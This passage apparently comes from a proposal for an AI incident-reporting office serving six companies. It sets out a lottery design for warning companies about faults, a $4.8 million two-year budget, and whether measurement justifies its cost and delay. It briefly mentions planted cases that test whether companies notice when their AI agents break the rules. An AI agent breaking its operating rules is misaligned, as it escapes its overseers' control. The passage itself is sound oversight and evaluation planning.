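The last test needs a second lottery. The office warns all six companies about serious faults immediately. For each minor fault, it draws three companies to warn immediately and warns the other three a month later. Twenty minor faults would give 60 cases with a prompt warning and 60 without, enough for about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 65 percent if the cases were independent. The real chance would be lower, because the same six companies appear each time and the cases would not be fully independent. If planted cases show in any month that companies are reporting less than they did at the baseline, the office should stop and find out why.

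The costs below are rough and assume $250,000 a year for each member of staff. They leave out the companies' own time.

| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| Reporting office: six staff and a secure system | $3.6 million |
| Evaluation: one and a half posts | $750,000 |
| Planted cases and tests for faults | $200,000 |
| Independent review at the end | $125,000 |
| Access agreements and security | $100,000 |
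| Recorded forecasts of each result | $25,000 |
| Total | $4.8 million |

The figure for the independent review covers half a year of one person's work, about as much time as METR spent at Anthropic. Measurement costs $1.2 million, a quarter of the total.

### Is there time to measure?

A quarter of the budget is a lot to spend on checking, and someone who expects dangerous AI within two years could object that this money and these people should go into the work itself. At month 12, about $2.4 million, half the budget, remains. If the programme has an even chance of failing its check at that point, being able to stop it saves $1.2 million on average, which equals the cost of the measurement. If the funder is already 80 percent sure that the programme will pass, the average saving is only $480,000. The measurement is then worth its cost only if other people will use the result, such as a government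 deciding whether to make reporting compulsory. A good programme could also fail the check through bad luck.

The delay matters more than the money. Collecting the baseline adds little delay because the office isn't ready to open anyway, but three of the six companies wait nine months to join. If one of those three has a serious incident in month eight that joining earlier would have prevented, the comparison will have done real harm. A funder who thinks the danger is that close should let all six companies join at once and accept weaker evidence.

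With only two years left, a funder who backs the wrong project may not get a second try, so an early warning of failure is more useful than it would be with more time. Even without the lotteries, the planted cases would show within a few months whether companies notice when their agents break the rules. If a company missed a case, its engineers could start on a fix that week.
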